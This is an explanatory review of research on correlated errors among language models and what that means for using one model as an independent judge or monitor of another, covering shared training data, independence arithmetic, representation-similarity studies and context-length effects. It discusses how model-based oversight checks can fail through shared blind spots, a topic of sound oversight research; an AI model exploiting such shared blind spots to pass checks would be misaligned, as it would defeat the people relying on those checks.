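# Correlated Predictions Among Language Models and Their Use as Independent Checks

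## What it means for one model to check another independently

A language model is a program that learns from text to predict missing or following words. It writes sentences, code or answers to questions by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and adding one token at a time. People now routinely use one language model to check another's output, usually assuming without saying so that the second model will not make the same mistakes as the first. But two models' predictions can be correlated, meaning that knowing one model's answers or mistakes helps predict the other's. The stronger the correlation between their mistakes, the less the second model adds as a check.

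*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes this kind of checking as "a default instrument of AI oversight". Language models grade other models' answers on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They also filter training text, supply reward signals for later training, and monitor deployed systems for bad behaviour. A model in this role is called a judge, and a group of judges whose verdicts are combined is called a panel. Models are attractive as judges because they are cheaper, faster and more plentiful than human reviewers.

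Suppose a company has one model write a change to its software and asks a second model whether the change is correct. If the second model finds nothing wrong, the company treats the agreement as confirmation and installs the change. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) notes that many researchers use a separate model as the judge because a model may favour its own output. But agreement alone doesn't show that the change is correct, because both models may have overlooked the same bug. This can happen even when the judge comes from another developer, which seems safer still. Gorbett and his co-authors call this damaging case false agreement, in which two checkers accept the same false claim and neither objects.

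### Why different developers use overlapping text

Models from rival companies have separate owners, names and computers. Their training text is much less separate.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a broad collection. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, writes in the model card for its V4 model that it uses public information from the internet at this stage to build a broad understanding of the world. *Common Corpus*, a paper about an open training collection, reports that several recent models, including DeepSeek v3 and Meta's Llama 4, were pretrained on between 14 and 36 trillion tokens (*Common Corpus*, 2025). Post-training follows and uses smaller, more specialised material, such as examples of instructions with good responses and records of which answers people preferred.

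Few organisations can gather that much text from scratch, so most start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a small Californian nonprofit has been collecting since 2008. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) explains that developers usually take a large portion of these pages and add smaller sources they consider high in quality, such as Wikipedia, the scientific paper archive arXiv and the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg. The smaller sources alone do not supply enough text. For GPT-3, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, more than 80% of the tokens came from Common Crawl. Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023 were trained on the archive.

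The raw Common Crawl archive contains menus, error messages, duplicates and abusive material, so developers filter it first. Baack found that developers reuse a handful of filtered versions, especially C4, which Google's parent company Alphabet produced, and Pile-CC, which the research group EleutherAI made for its training collection, The Pile. Sometimes a developer includes this material because others have. BigScience, a research collaboration that built an open multilingual model, kept a filtered portion of Common Crawl in its data because leaving it out might have spoiled comparisons with earlier models.

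*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) compared ten large training collections and found that two of them, The Pile and RedPajama, have the same longest document. It is the *International Encyclopedia of the Social & Behavioral Sciences*, which runs to more than 28 million tokens in The Pile. Both collections took it from Books3, a set of digitised books. EleutherAI used The Pile to train its Pythia models. RedPajama is an attempt by outsiders to rebuild the training data of Meta's LLaMA, and it follows LLaMA's list of seven sources: Common Crawl, C4, GitHub, Wikipedia, books, arXiv and Stack Exchange (*RedPajama*, 2024).

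There is less evidence about the newest commercial models, though a European law has recently added some. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the official template calls for a list of all large publicly available datasets, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 also lists Common Crawl, along with datasets from GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Mistral AI (2026), a French developer, names Common Crawl for its small model Ministral 3. A customer who picks a judge from a different one of these three companies is therefore still picking a model trained partly on Common Crawl.

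It is unknown how much of the Common Crawl archive any two models trained on it share. The archive comes out in dated versions, and most providers do not state which one they used, as the research group AIAL complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Other developers disclose less. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names no datasets for the Gemini 3 Pro family and gives only broad sectors such as education, government and law. SpacexAI, formerly xAI, refers just as generally to publicly available sources on the internet in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

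Some of the training material does differ. Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), and Anthropic reports that part of its data comes from physical texts it acquired. The large companies also run their own crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, but separate crawlers can collect the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their crawled pages as including reference sites, technical material and document-sharing sites.

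Filtering also makes collections differ. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) examined seven large open collections, all derived from Common Crawl. Their makers had extracted, cleaned and selected the pages differently, and the differences were large enough that a passage's collection of origin could be identified fairly reliably. Most developers therefore have overlapping training data, but not the same data. Outsiders can measure how much overlaps for open collections, but can mostly only guess for commercial ones.

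This overlap could make checks less reliable. If an entry in that shared encyclopedia gave a wrong date, training on either The Pile or RedPajama would expose a model to the error, and a model trained on one might then approve the date when a model trained on the other repeated it. This mechanism is a conjecture, since overlap between datasets does not show that shared text causes shared mistakes.

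### What independence means

In probability theory, two events are independent when the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. An equivalent definition is that the probability of both happening equals the product of their separate probabilities:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B)$$

For checkers, the relevant events are misses. Take three checkers, each of which misses 10% of the defects in the work it examines, and suppose that a defect gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, the share that gets through is

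$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. Out of 10,000 defects, the first checker misses 1,000. The second catches 90% of those and leaves 100, and the third leaves 10.

If all three checkers miss the same defects, the 1,000 out of 10,000 that the first misses also get past the second and third. That is 10% of the defects, a hundred times as many as before, and adding more checkers of the same kind would not lower that share.

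Each checker is 90% accurate in both cases, so a buyer who tested the three separately and looked only at their scores could not tell the good panel from the useless one. To tell them apart, the buyer would have to give all three checkers the same defects and compare their results on each defect.

Checkers can catch more defects together than they would if their errors were independent. Three checkers that each miss 10% of defects could each miss a different tenth, and then no defect would get past all three. Their miss rates alone therefore establish only that between 0% and 10% of defects get past all three. Gorbett and his co-authors give a similar example with two checkers that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If their errors overlap as much as possible, 5% do, because the two cannot share more errors than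 the better checker makes.

The value of a second check depends on whether the second checker misses the same defects as the first. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pieces of work are defective, and each checker approves all sound work but misses 10% of defects. The first checker approves 820 pieces, of which 20, or about 2.4%, are defective. If the second checker's misses are independent, it approves 802 of those 820, of which only 2 are defective. This cuts the defective share roughly tenfold, to about 0.25%. If it instead misses the same defects as the first, it approves all 820 and the share stays at 2.4%. Its approval then adds no information, even though the two models agree on every one of those pieces.

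Two models can miss the same errors even if competing companies run them and they never communicate. They might have learned the same falsehood, or the error might be one that almost any checker would find hard to detect. Keeping the models apart during the check prevents one from copying the other's verdict, but it doesn't remove these other two sources of dependence.

### Similar representations, shared answers and shared mistakes

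Researchers call two models similar in several senses, but only one of these directly affects how useful one model is as a check on the other.

Two models may have similar internal representations, which are the lists of numbers a model uses to encode a text while processing it. The two models' lists can look entirely different and still carry much the same information, so that a formula can recover a good part of one from the other. Models that encode a question in closely related ways could still answer it differently, because later computation turns the encoding into an answer and the developers may have trained that part differently. Gorbett and his co-authors stress that models can also reach identical outputs by distinct internal paths. Kim and colleagues mention similar representations as a possible explanation of shared mistakes. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but someone still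 has to observe the mistakes directly.

Agreement in answers is easy to observe but also easy to misread, because two accurate models will often agree just by both being right. If each answers 95% of a set of questions correctly, they can disagree on at most 10% of them, however differently they work internally. Two perfect models would agree on everything and share no mistakes. High agreement is therefore not a sign of a defect, and it would be a mistake to choose a judge merely because it often disagrees with the model under review, since an inaccurate judge would too.

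The table gives two invented pairs of models, each answering 100 yes-or-no questions.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers by each model | 90 | 80 |
| Both models right | 81 | 71 |
| Exactly one model right | 18 | 18 |
| Both models wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Questions on which the models agree | 82 | 82 |

Both pairs agree on 82 questions. In the first pair, the errors are independent, and both models are wrong on one question, as expected from the product of two 10% error rates. In the second pair, both models are wrong on 11 questions, whereas independent errors would give 4. Someone who relied on agreement would accept one wrong answer from the first pair and 11 from the second, and couldn't detect this difference from the agreement rate.

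Shared mistakes weaken a check, and detecting them normally requires knowing the right answers. Kim and colleagues therefore set aside the questions that both models answer correctly and look at those that both get wrong. On a multiple-choice question with four options, two models can both be wrong but choose different options, and anyone who compares their answers can see that they disagree. If two judges can only accept or reject a claim, and both are wrong about a false one, then both have accepted it and comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error.

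## Predicting one model's representations from those of other models

If a formula can reproduce one model's internal representations from those of other models, that model may seem to add little to a panel that already includes the others. Zhang (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Language Model Decomposition* about BERT, which Google released in 2018, and eleven later models of the same type. Developers mainly use these models, which don't write text, to turn passages into numbers that a search engine or classifier can work with. Most of the models learn by filling in hidden words in a passage.

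### Zhang's method

A model of this type passes a text through a stack of layers, each of which produces one vector (a list of numbers) per token. Zhang averaged the last layer's vectors to get a single vector $u(x)$ for each text $x$. This vector has 768 entries in all twelve models.

Zhang then picked one model as the target and approximated its vector from the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ of the other models:

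$$u(x) = W_1 v_1(x) + W_2 v_2(x) + \dots + W_k v_k(x) + b + e(x)$$

Each $W_i$ is a 768 by 768 matrix of weights that stay the same for every text. A matrix is necessary because two models may store the same information in different positions, so each entry of the target's vector must be able to depend on all the entries of another model's vector. The vector $b$ is a constant shift, and $e(x)$ is the prediction error.

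The best weights are those that make the average squared length of $e(x)$ as small as possible. To find them, Zhang subtracted each model's mean, so that $b$ drops out, stacked the other models' vectors into one long vector $z$, and put the matrices side by side in one wide matrix $W$. The quantity to minimise is then $E\|u - Wz\|^2$, where $E$ means the average over texts. Its gradient is $2(W\,E[zz^\top] - E[uz^\top])$, and setting that to zero gives the least-squares solution:

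$$W = E[uz^\top]\,\big(E[zz^\top]\big)^{-1}$$

The first factor measures how each entry of the target's vector varies with each entry of the other models' vectors. The second corrects for overlap among those vectors, so that information two of them share is not counted twice.

The same overlap causes a numerical problem. When two of the predicting models carry nearly identical information, many choices of $W$ fit almost equally well, and inverting $E[zz^\top]$ magnifies rounding errors. Zhang therefore added a small penalty on large weights, $\lambda\|W\|^2$, which replaces the inverse with $(\lambda I + E[zz^\top])^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty guarantees a single best solution, which a computer can find reliably.

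The score compares what the formula misses with how much the target's vector varies from text to text:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E\|e(x)\|^2}{E\|u(x) - E[u(x)]\|^2}$$

A formula that does no better than always guessing the average vector scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

If each model represents a text with a single number, $W$ is a slope, $w = E[uv]/E[v^2]$, and the method amounts to fitting a line. Suppose the target's number $u$ has a variance of 9, the other model's number $v$ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4.8. The slope is 4.8/4 = 1.2, and the variance left over is 9 − 1.2 × 4.8 = 3.24, so $R^2$ = 1 − 3.24/9 = 0.64. This equals the square of the correlation coefficient, which is 4.8/(3 × 2) = 0.8.

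### The result for twelve models

Zhang fitted the weights on 512,000 passages from English Wikipedia and BooksCorpus and computed the scores on another 51,200, predicting each model's representations from those of the other eleven. Zhang calls the average of the twelve scores a correlation and writes it as ρ. "Group R²" is a clearer name, because ρ more often stands for the correlation between two models' errors. The group R² was 91.25% for passages of 512 tokens and lower for shorter ones.

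RoBERTa was the most predictable model, at 95.5%. Two multilingual models, XLM-R (86.9%) and multilingual BERT (83.1%), scored lowest. Zhang guesses that they contain knowledge from other languages that the English models lack. Zhang also compared the models in pairs and found that distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one, were very close to their originals.

The panel contains three such distilled models together with their originals, and training of a fourth model, Longformer, started from RoBERTa's weights. These relationships explain little of the high average. The seven models with a close relative among the other eleven average 92.2%, and the five without one still average 90.0%.

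### Does a high R² make the models redundant?

The 91% supports much less than Zhang inferred from it. Zhang took it as a sign that the leading models of the time were "highly redundant" and that building more of the same would bring no new knowledge.

Zhang fitted the weights on one set of passages and scored them on another, so a formula that only reflected coincidences would have scored near zero. However, two computations on the same text nearly always give related results, whether or not they involve any learning. For example, two programs could each assign a random vector to every word and then average the vectors over a passage. Both averages would depend only on how often each word occurs, and word frequencies vary in regular ways, since a passage that mentions a goalkeeper probably mentions a ball too. A regression could therefore recover much of one average from the other, even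 though neither program has learned anything. Zhang's regressions could pick up many such relationships, because eleven models supply 8,448 numbers for each passage and the formula has about 6.5 million weights.

Zhang did not repeat the measurement on untrained networks with random weights, so it is unclear how much of the 91% comes from training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared trained and untrained networks for fourteen newer models that do write text. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two models arrange a set of texts relative to one another. Like R², it reduces to the squared correlation when each model gives one number per text. On 800 reasoning problems, pairs of untrained networks scored 0.864 on average and pairs of trained ones 0.612. Training also made the models less alike on a second measure,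 the share of a text's five nearest neighbours that two models have in common, which fell from 59% to 44%. These results show that a high similarity score need not come from anything the models learned. They don't settle what Zhang's R² would be for untrained networks, since a regression with millions of weights can find correspondences that CKA misses.

The choice of test passages is another weakness. Google had pretrained BERT on Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, so Zhang mostly compared the models on text that at least some of them had already seen. Zhang repeated the experiment on Wikicorpus and found a group R² of 93.0%, but that collection also consists of Wikipedia articles. Zhang acknowledges that a test on text none of the models had trained on was still missing.

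The remaining 9% could still matter to a checker. R² adds up variation over all 768 entries, so it mostly reflects whatever varies most from text to text, probably things like topic and style. Suppose all entries vary equally and one of them records whether a sentence contains a negation. If the formula predicted every other entry perfectly and this one not at all, R² would still be 99.9%, even though that one entry could affect whether a checker judges a claim true or false.

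Two models could disagree even if the R² were 100%, because they can turn matching representations into different answers. Zhang did not measure the models' answers or mistakes, so the 91% is not the chance that two models make the same error and cannot be converted into it.

### Linear relations in generative models

BERT-type models are also very different from the models that now write and review text. Newer work has looked for the same kind of dependence in generative models, and some of it studies properties more closely related to their predictions.

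A generative model computes its next-token probabilities from raw scores called logits, one per token in its vocabulary. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) arranged these scores in large tables. Each row represents the opening of a text, and each column represents a possible continuation together with a candidate for the token after it. They found that the tables contain far less independent information than their size suggests, and that a model's scores after one opening are often close to a weighted sum of its scores after several unrelated openings.

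They then checked whether the mixtures that hold in one model also hold in another. They compared two sizes of OLMo with small versions of Llama, Gemma and Mamba, which, unlike the others, is not a transformer. For every pair of trained models, the sets of linear relations overlapped considerably. They also included the control that Zhang lacked, an untrained copy of OLMo, which shared only slightly more relations with the trained models than random tables would. This is consistent with Usama and Chang's result, because Usama and Chang compared untrained networks with each other, and untrained networks can resemble one another through their common design without resembling a trained one.

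Output scores are closer to predictions than internal vectors are, but two models can have the same relations among their scores and still make different predictions. Swapping the "yes" and "no" columns in a model's table of scores, for example, preserves every relation among the rows but reverses the model's answer to every yes-or-no question.

A pattern common to all models may not come from training. In *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026) sorted the scores for a single next token from highest to lowest and found that in every model they follow nearly the same kind of curve, $z_{(r)} \approx \mu - \alpha \log r$, where $r$ is the rank. The curve fits with an R² of about 0.99, but sorted random numbers from a normal distribution fit it equally well. Only the steepness $\alpha$ reflected training, rising from about 0.2 in an untrained model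 to between 1.4 and 1.7 in trained ones.

Other researchers have returned to internal vectors. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed predicting each layer of a target model by multiplying every layer of a source model by a matrix and adding the results. This is Zhang's formula with the layers of one model in place of several models. They thought it would take too much compute to train and left it to others. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained something close to it. Their map sets how much each source layer contributes for each prompt, then applies a single, partly non-linear transformation to the mixture. They tested it on all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

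For models of similar size, the predicted vector was closer to the target's real vector for that prompt than to its vectors for the other 299 test prompts in 83% of cases. An ordinary linear regression between matching layers reached 54%, and guessing would give 0.3%. The 83% is impressive, though a map that conveyed only the topic of each prompt might do well on such a varied set. Sudakov and colleagues also compared the five most likely next tokens and found an overlap equivalent to about three of the five. The predicted vectors were thus much less reliable for predicting what the target model would write next than for identifying the prompt.

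All these methods except the sorting of scores need both models to process the same texts. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement for embeddings, the vectors that represent whole texts in search systems. They learned to translate one model's embeddings into another's using two collections of vectors that came from different texts. The translations were close to the second model's real embeddings even when the models differed in design, size and training data. This creates a security risk, because someone who steals a database containing only embeddings can extract sensitive information about the underlying documents. The result is also strong evidence that the models share a common structure, because the method has no matched examples and can only use similarities in how the two models arrange texts in general.

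### Are representations converging?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three co-authors proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model works with text and another with images. As evidence, they reported that similarity scores between models' representations rose with capability. If the hypothesis were right, the dependence between models would grow as they improved.

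Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model size alone can raise these scores. Wider models have longer vectors, and when vectors are long and the sample contains few texts, scores such as CKA come out well above zero even for unrelated representations. Deeper models have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a high score by chance becomes more likely.

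Their correction is to shuffle the pairing, so that one model's vector for a text is matched with the other model's vector for some random text, and to repeat the whole calculation many times. The score that only 5% of the results exceed becomes the new zero point $\tau$. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

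so a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 shrinks to about 0.17. Gröger and his co-authors applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and an image model. Before the correction, CKA scores followed the language model's capability closely, with a correlation of 0.86, but afterwards the correlation was 0.45. Scores that only ask which items are each other's nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85. They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods and found little evidence of convergence in the overall layout.

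*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while the measures that lost their trend are global and depend on them. To separate the two, the researchers built a global measure that also ignores distances. For each model, they drew the shortest network of links that connects all the items, then counted the links that two models' networks share. With the same correction, this overlap also grew with capability. When they also required the models to agree on the lengths of the shared links, the trend faded in both local and global measures. Models seem to agree increasingly on which items belong together, but much less on how far apart they are.

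Both groups paired language models with models of images or video, so their results about growing similarity may not hold between two language models. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of how similar language models are now. It measured how similar every pair of 5,000 English nouns is within each of eight language models. One model's similarities correlated at 0.74 on average with the combined similarities of the other seven. FastText, an older table of fixed word vectors, reached only 0.20, so the modern models share something that a simple word table doesn't capture. About half of a noun's five nearest neighbours in one model were also among its five nearest in the combined data. Predicting a model's similarities between unfamiliar nouns from the other models and two older sets of word vectors gave an R² of 0.57. Adding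 the target model's own answers in word-association tasks raised it to 0.59. This small rise means that the target model's behaviour reflects some of what the other models couldn't predict.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found a similar split for whole sentences. They checked whether sixteen language models rank the distances between sentences in the same order. Agreement was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. Some of that drop may come from counting a pair as close if either model placed it close, which brings in pairs on which the models differ. Still, the models evidently agree much less on fine distinctions than on the broad layout, and a checker often has to judge fine distinctions.

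Their other experiments suggest which distinctions the agreement depends on. In one, they reversed the roles in the sentences given to one of the two models, so that a president who advised a doctor became a doctor who advised a president. The agreement barely changed, which suggests that it depended mainly on the words the sentences shared. Adding or removing a negation reduced the agreement much more, from 0.43 to 0.18. When both models received lists of non-words, the agreement was still 0.31. Two models can therefore look quite similar by this measure even when their inputs differ in who did what to whom, or when the inputs are nonsense.

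### Similar representations with different answers

Usama and Chang found that two models' representations were less similar on problems the models answered the same way (a CKA of 0.906) than on problems they answered differently (0.951). This is the opposite of what we would expect if similar representations led to similar answers. Similarity was highest on problems that both models got wrong (0.959), lower on problems that only one got wrong (0.935), and lowest on problems that both solved (0.897). Similarity seems to increase with a problem's difficulty more than with agreement between the models. On the mathematics problems, however, it was lower for harder ones.

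Differences in group size could produce some of these gaps, because Usama and Chang did not apply the shuffling correction and raw CKA rises when there are fewer problems to compare. The gap between earlier and later layers was much larger. The models' representations were similar in the layers up to the point where a simple classifier could begin to tell whether the model would answer correctly, with an average CKA between models of 0.875, but much less similar in the layers after it, where the average was 0.274.

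Usama and Chang advise against using differences in representations to pick models for a panel of checkers. They recommend comparing the models' outputs on problems of similar difficulty instead.

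## How dependence changes with the length of the text

Zhang's 91% figure for twelve BERT-type models applies to passages of 512 tokens, roughly a page. For passages of 16 tokens, about one sentence, the figure was 73%. If mistakes followed the same pattern, a second model would be less useful as a check on long documents than on short ones, and people most want help checking long documents.

Zhang measured the group R² at six lengths on two collections of text. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the Wikipedia and BooksCorpus figures.

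| Tokens | Group R², Wikipedia and BooksCorpus | Group R², Wikicorpus | Unexplained share | Unexplained share if averaging removed only model-specific variation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 0.728 | 0.743 | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| 32 | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.214 | 0.157 |
| 64 | 0.844 | 0.854 | 0.156 | 0.085 |
| 128 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.126 | 0.045 |
| 256 | 0.900 | 0.915 | 0.100 | 0.023 |
| 512 | 0.9125 | 0.930 | 0.0875 | 0.012 |

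All twelve models were more predictable at 512 tokens than at 16, but by very different amounts. XLNet, which was trained to predict words in shuffled order, went from 0.34 to 0.92, while the distilled version of RoBERTa went from 0.87 to 0.96. XLNet alone accounts for about a quarter of the rise in the average. RoBERTa and Longformer, which is derived from it, both dipped at 128 tokens on the first collection but not on Wikicorpus, so the dip is probably an artifact of the fitting, not an effect of length.

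### Does averaging explain the rise?

Zhang suspects that dependence changes with the length of the text, because an average over few token vectors varies more from passage to passage, which would make it harder to approximate.

This can't be the whole explanation, because R² already divides the prediction error by the variance of the target. Suppose that three quarters of the variance in a model's token vectors is shared with the other models and one quarter is its own, and that both parts vary independently from token to token. Averaging over 16 tokens divides both variances by 16, so R² stays at 0.75, as it would at any other length.

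For R² to rise, the shared part has to survive the averaging better than the model's own part. This is plausible, since a passage about football is usually still about football 500 tokens later, and any model's vectors will reflect that. In the simplest version, the shared part has a constant variance $P$ and the model's own part shrinks to $N/T$ when averaged over $T$ tokens:

$$\text{unexplained share} = \frac{N/T}{P + N/T} = \frac{N}{PT + N}$$

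The published unexplained share of variation falls from 0.272 at 16 tokens to 0.0875 at 512. It shrinks by about a fifth with each doubling of the length $T$, or roughly as $T^{-1/3}$. On Wikicorpus the exponent is slightly steeper, at about −0.38. If each doubling instead halved the ratio of unexplained to explained variation, the unexplained share would also roughly halve once it was small, and it would reach 0.012 at 512 tokens, about a seventh of the published figure.

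Averaging may well contribute, but the simple version predicts a much faster fall than Zhang found. One possible reason is that some of the variation specific to each model also persists through a text. If each model represents the topic partly in its own way, averaging won't remove that difference. If we add a term for this to the formula, along with some shared variation that does average out, and fit it to the figures at 16, 64 and 512 tokens, it predicts the figures at the other three lengths to within 0.6 percentage points. The unexplained share then levels off at about 7.5%. I wouldn't put much weight on that number, since the formula has three free parameters and there are only six data points. Neighbouring tokens also tend to have related vectors, so 512 tokens contain fewer than 512 independent observations, and this alone could slow the fall.

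Even two programs that have learned nothing and only average random word vectors would probably show some rise in dependence as the text gets longer. In a short passage, the averages depend on which few words happen to occur, and there are far more possible words than a vector of a few hundred numbers can keep apart. In a long passage, the word frequencies depend less on chance and more on the topic. Topics vary in fewer ways than individual words do, so one program's average should predict the other's better. Repeating the measurement on untrained networks at each length would show how much of the rise depends on learning.

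Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, demonstrated a related effect with random vectors. They studied cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A model's token vectors usually have a large component in common, and averaging preserves this component while shrinking the rest. By their formula and with their settings, the averages of two unrelated 16-token sequences have an expected cosine of about 0.28, and those of two 512-token sequences about 0.93. This effect can't explain Zhang's result, because Mitra and Kumar compared texts within one model, and R² subtracts the common component first. But it shows that a similarity score can rise steeply with length even when the models and the meaning stay the same.

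### Did the models read the same words?

Another possible explanation, besides averaging, is that models split text into tokens differently. Zhang cut each model's input at $T$ of its own tokens. A model that splits words more finely would reach that limit earlier in the passage and miss the end, so the twelve models did not always read the same words.

If one model needs 10% more tokens than another, it loses about the same fraction of the text at every length. The loss probably matters more in a short passage, because the last two words of a sentence can carry much of its content, while the last 50 words of a page mostly continue what came before. Mismatched inputs could therefore lower R² most at 16 tokens and create some of its rise with length, but the published tables are not enough to determine how much.

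Other researchers have avoided the problem. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) compares only the vector of the final token of a fixed prompt. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, studied which parts of a document receive the most attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. They spread each token's value over the characters it covers and used only the characters that every model had read. Across 67 models, each model's ranking correlated with the consensus of the others at 0.87 on average. This agreement showed no general rise with document length, and its link to length varied with the kind of text. Their measure keeps the positions in a document separate, whereas Zhang's averages over them. It also concerns attention rather than the final layer's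 vectors, so it doesn't refute the rise that Zhang found.

### Do next-word predictions agree more with longer context?

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) test this most directly in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They had groups of two or three models predict 128 consecutive tokens in each of 128 passages from 77 books. They varied the amount of preceding text from one token to 2,048, or to 32,768 for the Qwen models, but kept the tokens to be predicted the same, so any change in agreement had to come from the context.

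They pooled the models' predictions by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities, then measured how far each model's prediction was from the pooled one. This distance, which they call the spread, is zero when all the models predict the same probabilities. The spread shrank substantially over the first few tokens of context and changed little beyond about 16 tokens. For the three pairs of Qwen models, each further doubling of the context lowered it by 0.0011 to 0.0019 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits of information). For one Pythia group the change was indistinguishable from zero, and for models trained on the C4 collection the spread rose slightly.

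Increasing the context from 32 to 32,768 tokens, or ten doublings, lowers the Qwen spread by 0.011 to 0.019 nats. On recent web text, the fitted spread for pairs of Qwen models with about a billion parameters was 0.029 nats per byte, or very roughly 0.12 nats per token at four bytes per token. A thousandfold increase in context would then remove only about a tenth to a sixth of this spread. In Zhang's experiment, going from 16 to 512 tokens removed two thirds of the unexplained share.

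*Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) measured the loss of GPT-2 and GPT-J, meaning how little probability they gave to the words that came next, and found that it seemed to level off at 16 to 64 tokens of context. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained models of three different designs on the same text and found that the log-probabilities they gave to words in single sentences soon correlated at 0.93 or more. Most of the variation in these log-probabilities followed from how common a word is, which words usually precede it and how related it is to the rest of the sentence. If this holds for models generally, much of the agreement is present after only a few words.

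Predictions can have a correlation of 0.93 without being nearly equal. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) describes two models that use only word frequencies, one much more confident than the other. Their scores correlate almost perfectly, although their probabilities differ. Similar average losses are even weaker evidence that models make similar predictions. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that several models have nearly the same average loss at each context length, but they could reach the same average by doing badly on different words.

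*Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (Meng, 2026) measured agreement over much longer texts. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes the next few tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them, which saves time when the two agree. Meng had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solve 500 mathematics problems and compared its next-token probabilities with those of two smaller models. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, and the other gives each 0.5, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

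The overlap did not fall as the reasoning grew to about 12,000 tokens. It was slightly higher in the second half of a solution than in the first, by 0.010 for a small model from the same family and 0.030 for one from another family. Later parts contain more numbers and operators, on which the models nearly always agree. This shift explains 30–45% of a similar rise in how often the larger model accepted proposals. The overlap depended much more on the kind of token than on its position. At words such as "wait" and "however", where the reasoning may change direction, the overlap with the model from the other family was only 0.44.

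Before making these comparisons, Meng set aside the solutions that ran to at least 16,000 tokens. There were 46 of them when the larger model always chose its most probable token. In these, the larger model kept re-checking its own work without finishing and accepted nearly 99% of the small model's proposals, and all 46 ended with a wrong answer. Near-perfect agreement on a long text can mean that the text has become repetitive.

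Neither experiment provides much evidence about models from rival companies. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues varied the context only for models from the same developer, many of which differed only in the random numbers used in training. Meng's two families are both based on Qwen models, and the small models were given the larger one's text instead of generating their own.

### Do long answers converge or drift apart?

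When models write their own text, small differences could build up, since every word a model writes becomes part of its context. The evidence for this is thinner and mixed. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that in long conversations between models, the messages became more alike in wording, while their similarity in meaning stayed flat or fell. In *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026), whether the earlier conversation made replies more alike depended on the model.

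*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) compared research hypotheses written by twelve models. Models that wrote longer hypotheses tended to be more similar to the others. The correlation was weak for new hypotheses, about 0.3 on two sets of papers, and stronger when the models were recovering existing hypotheses, at 0.60 and 0.73. These figures compare wordy models with terse ones, so they don't measure how similarity changes as answers get longer.

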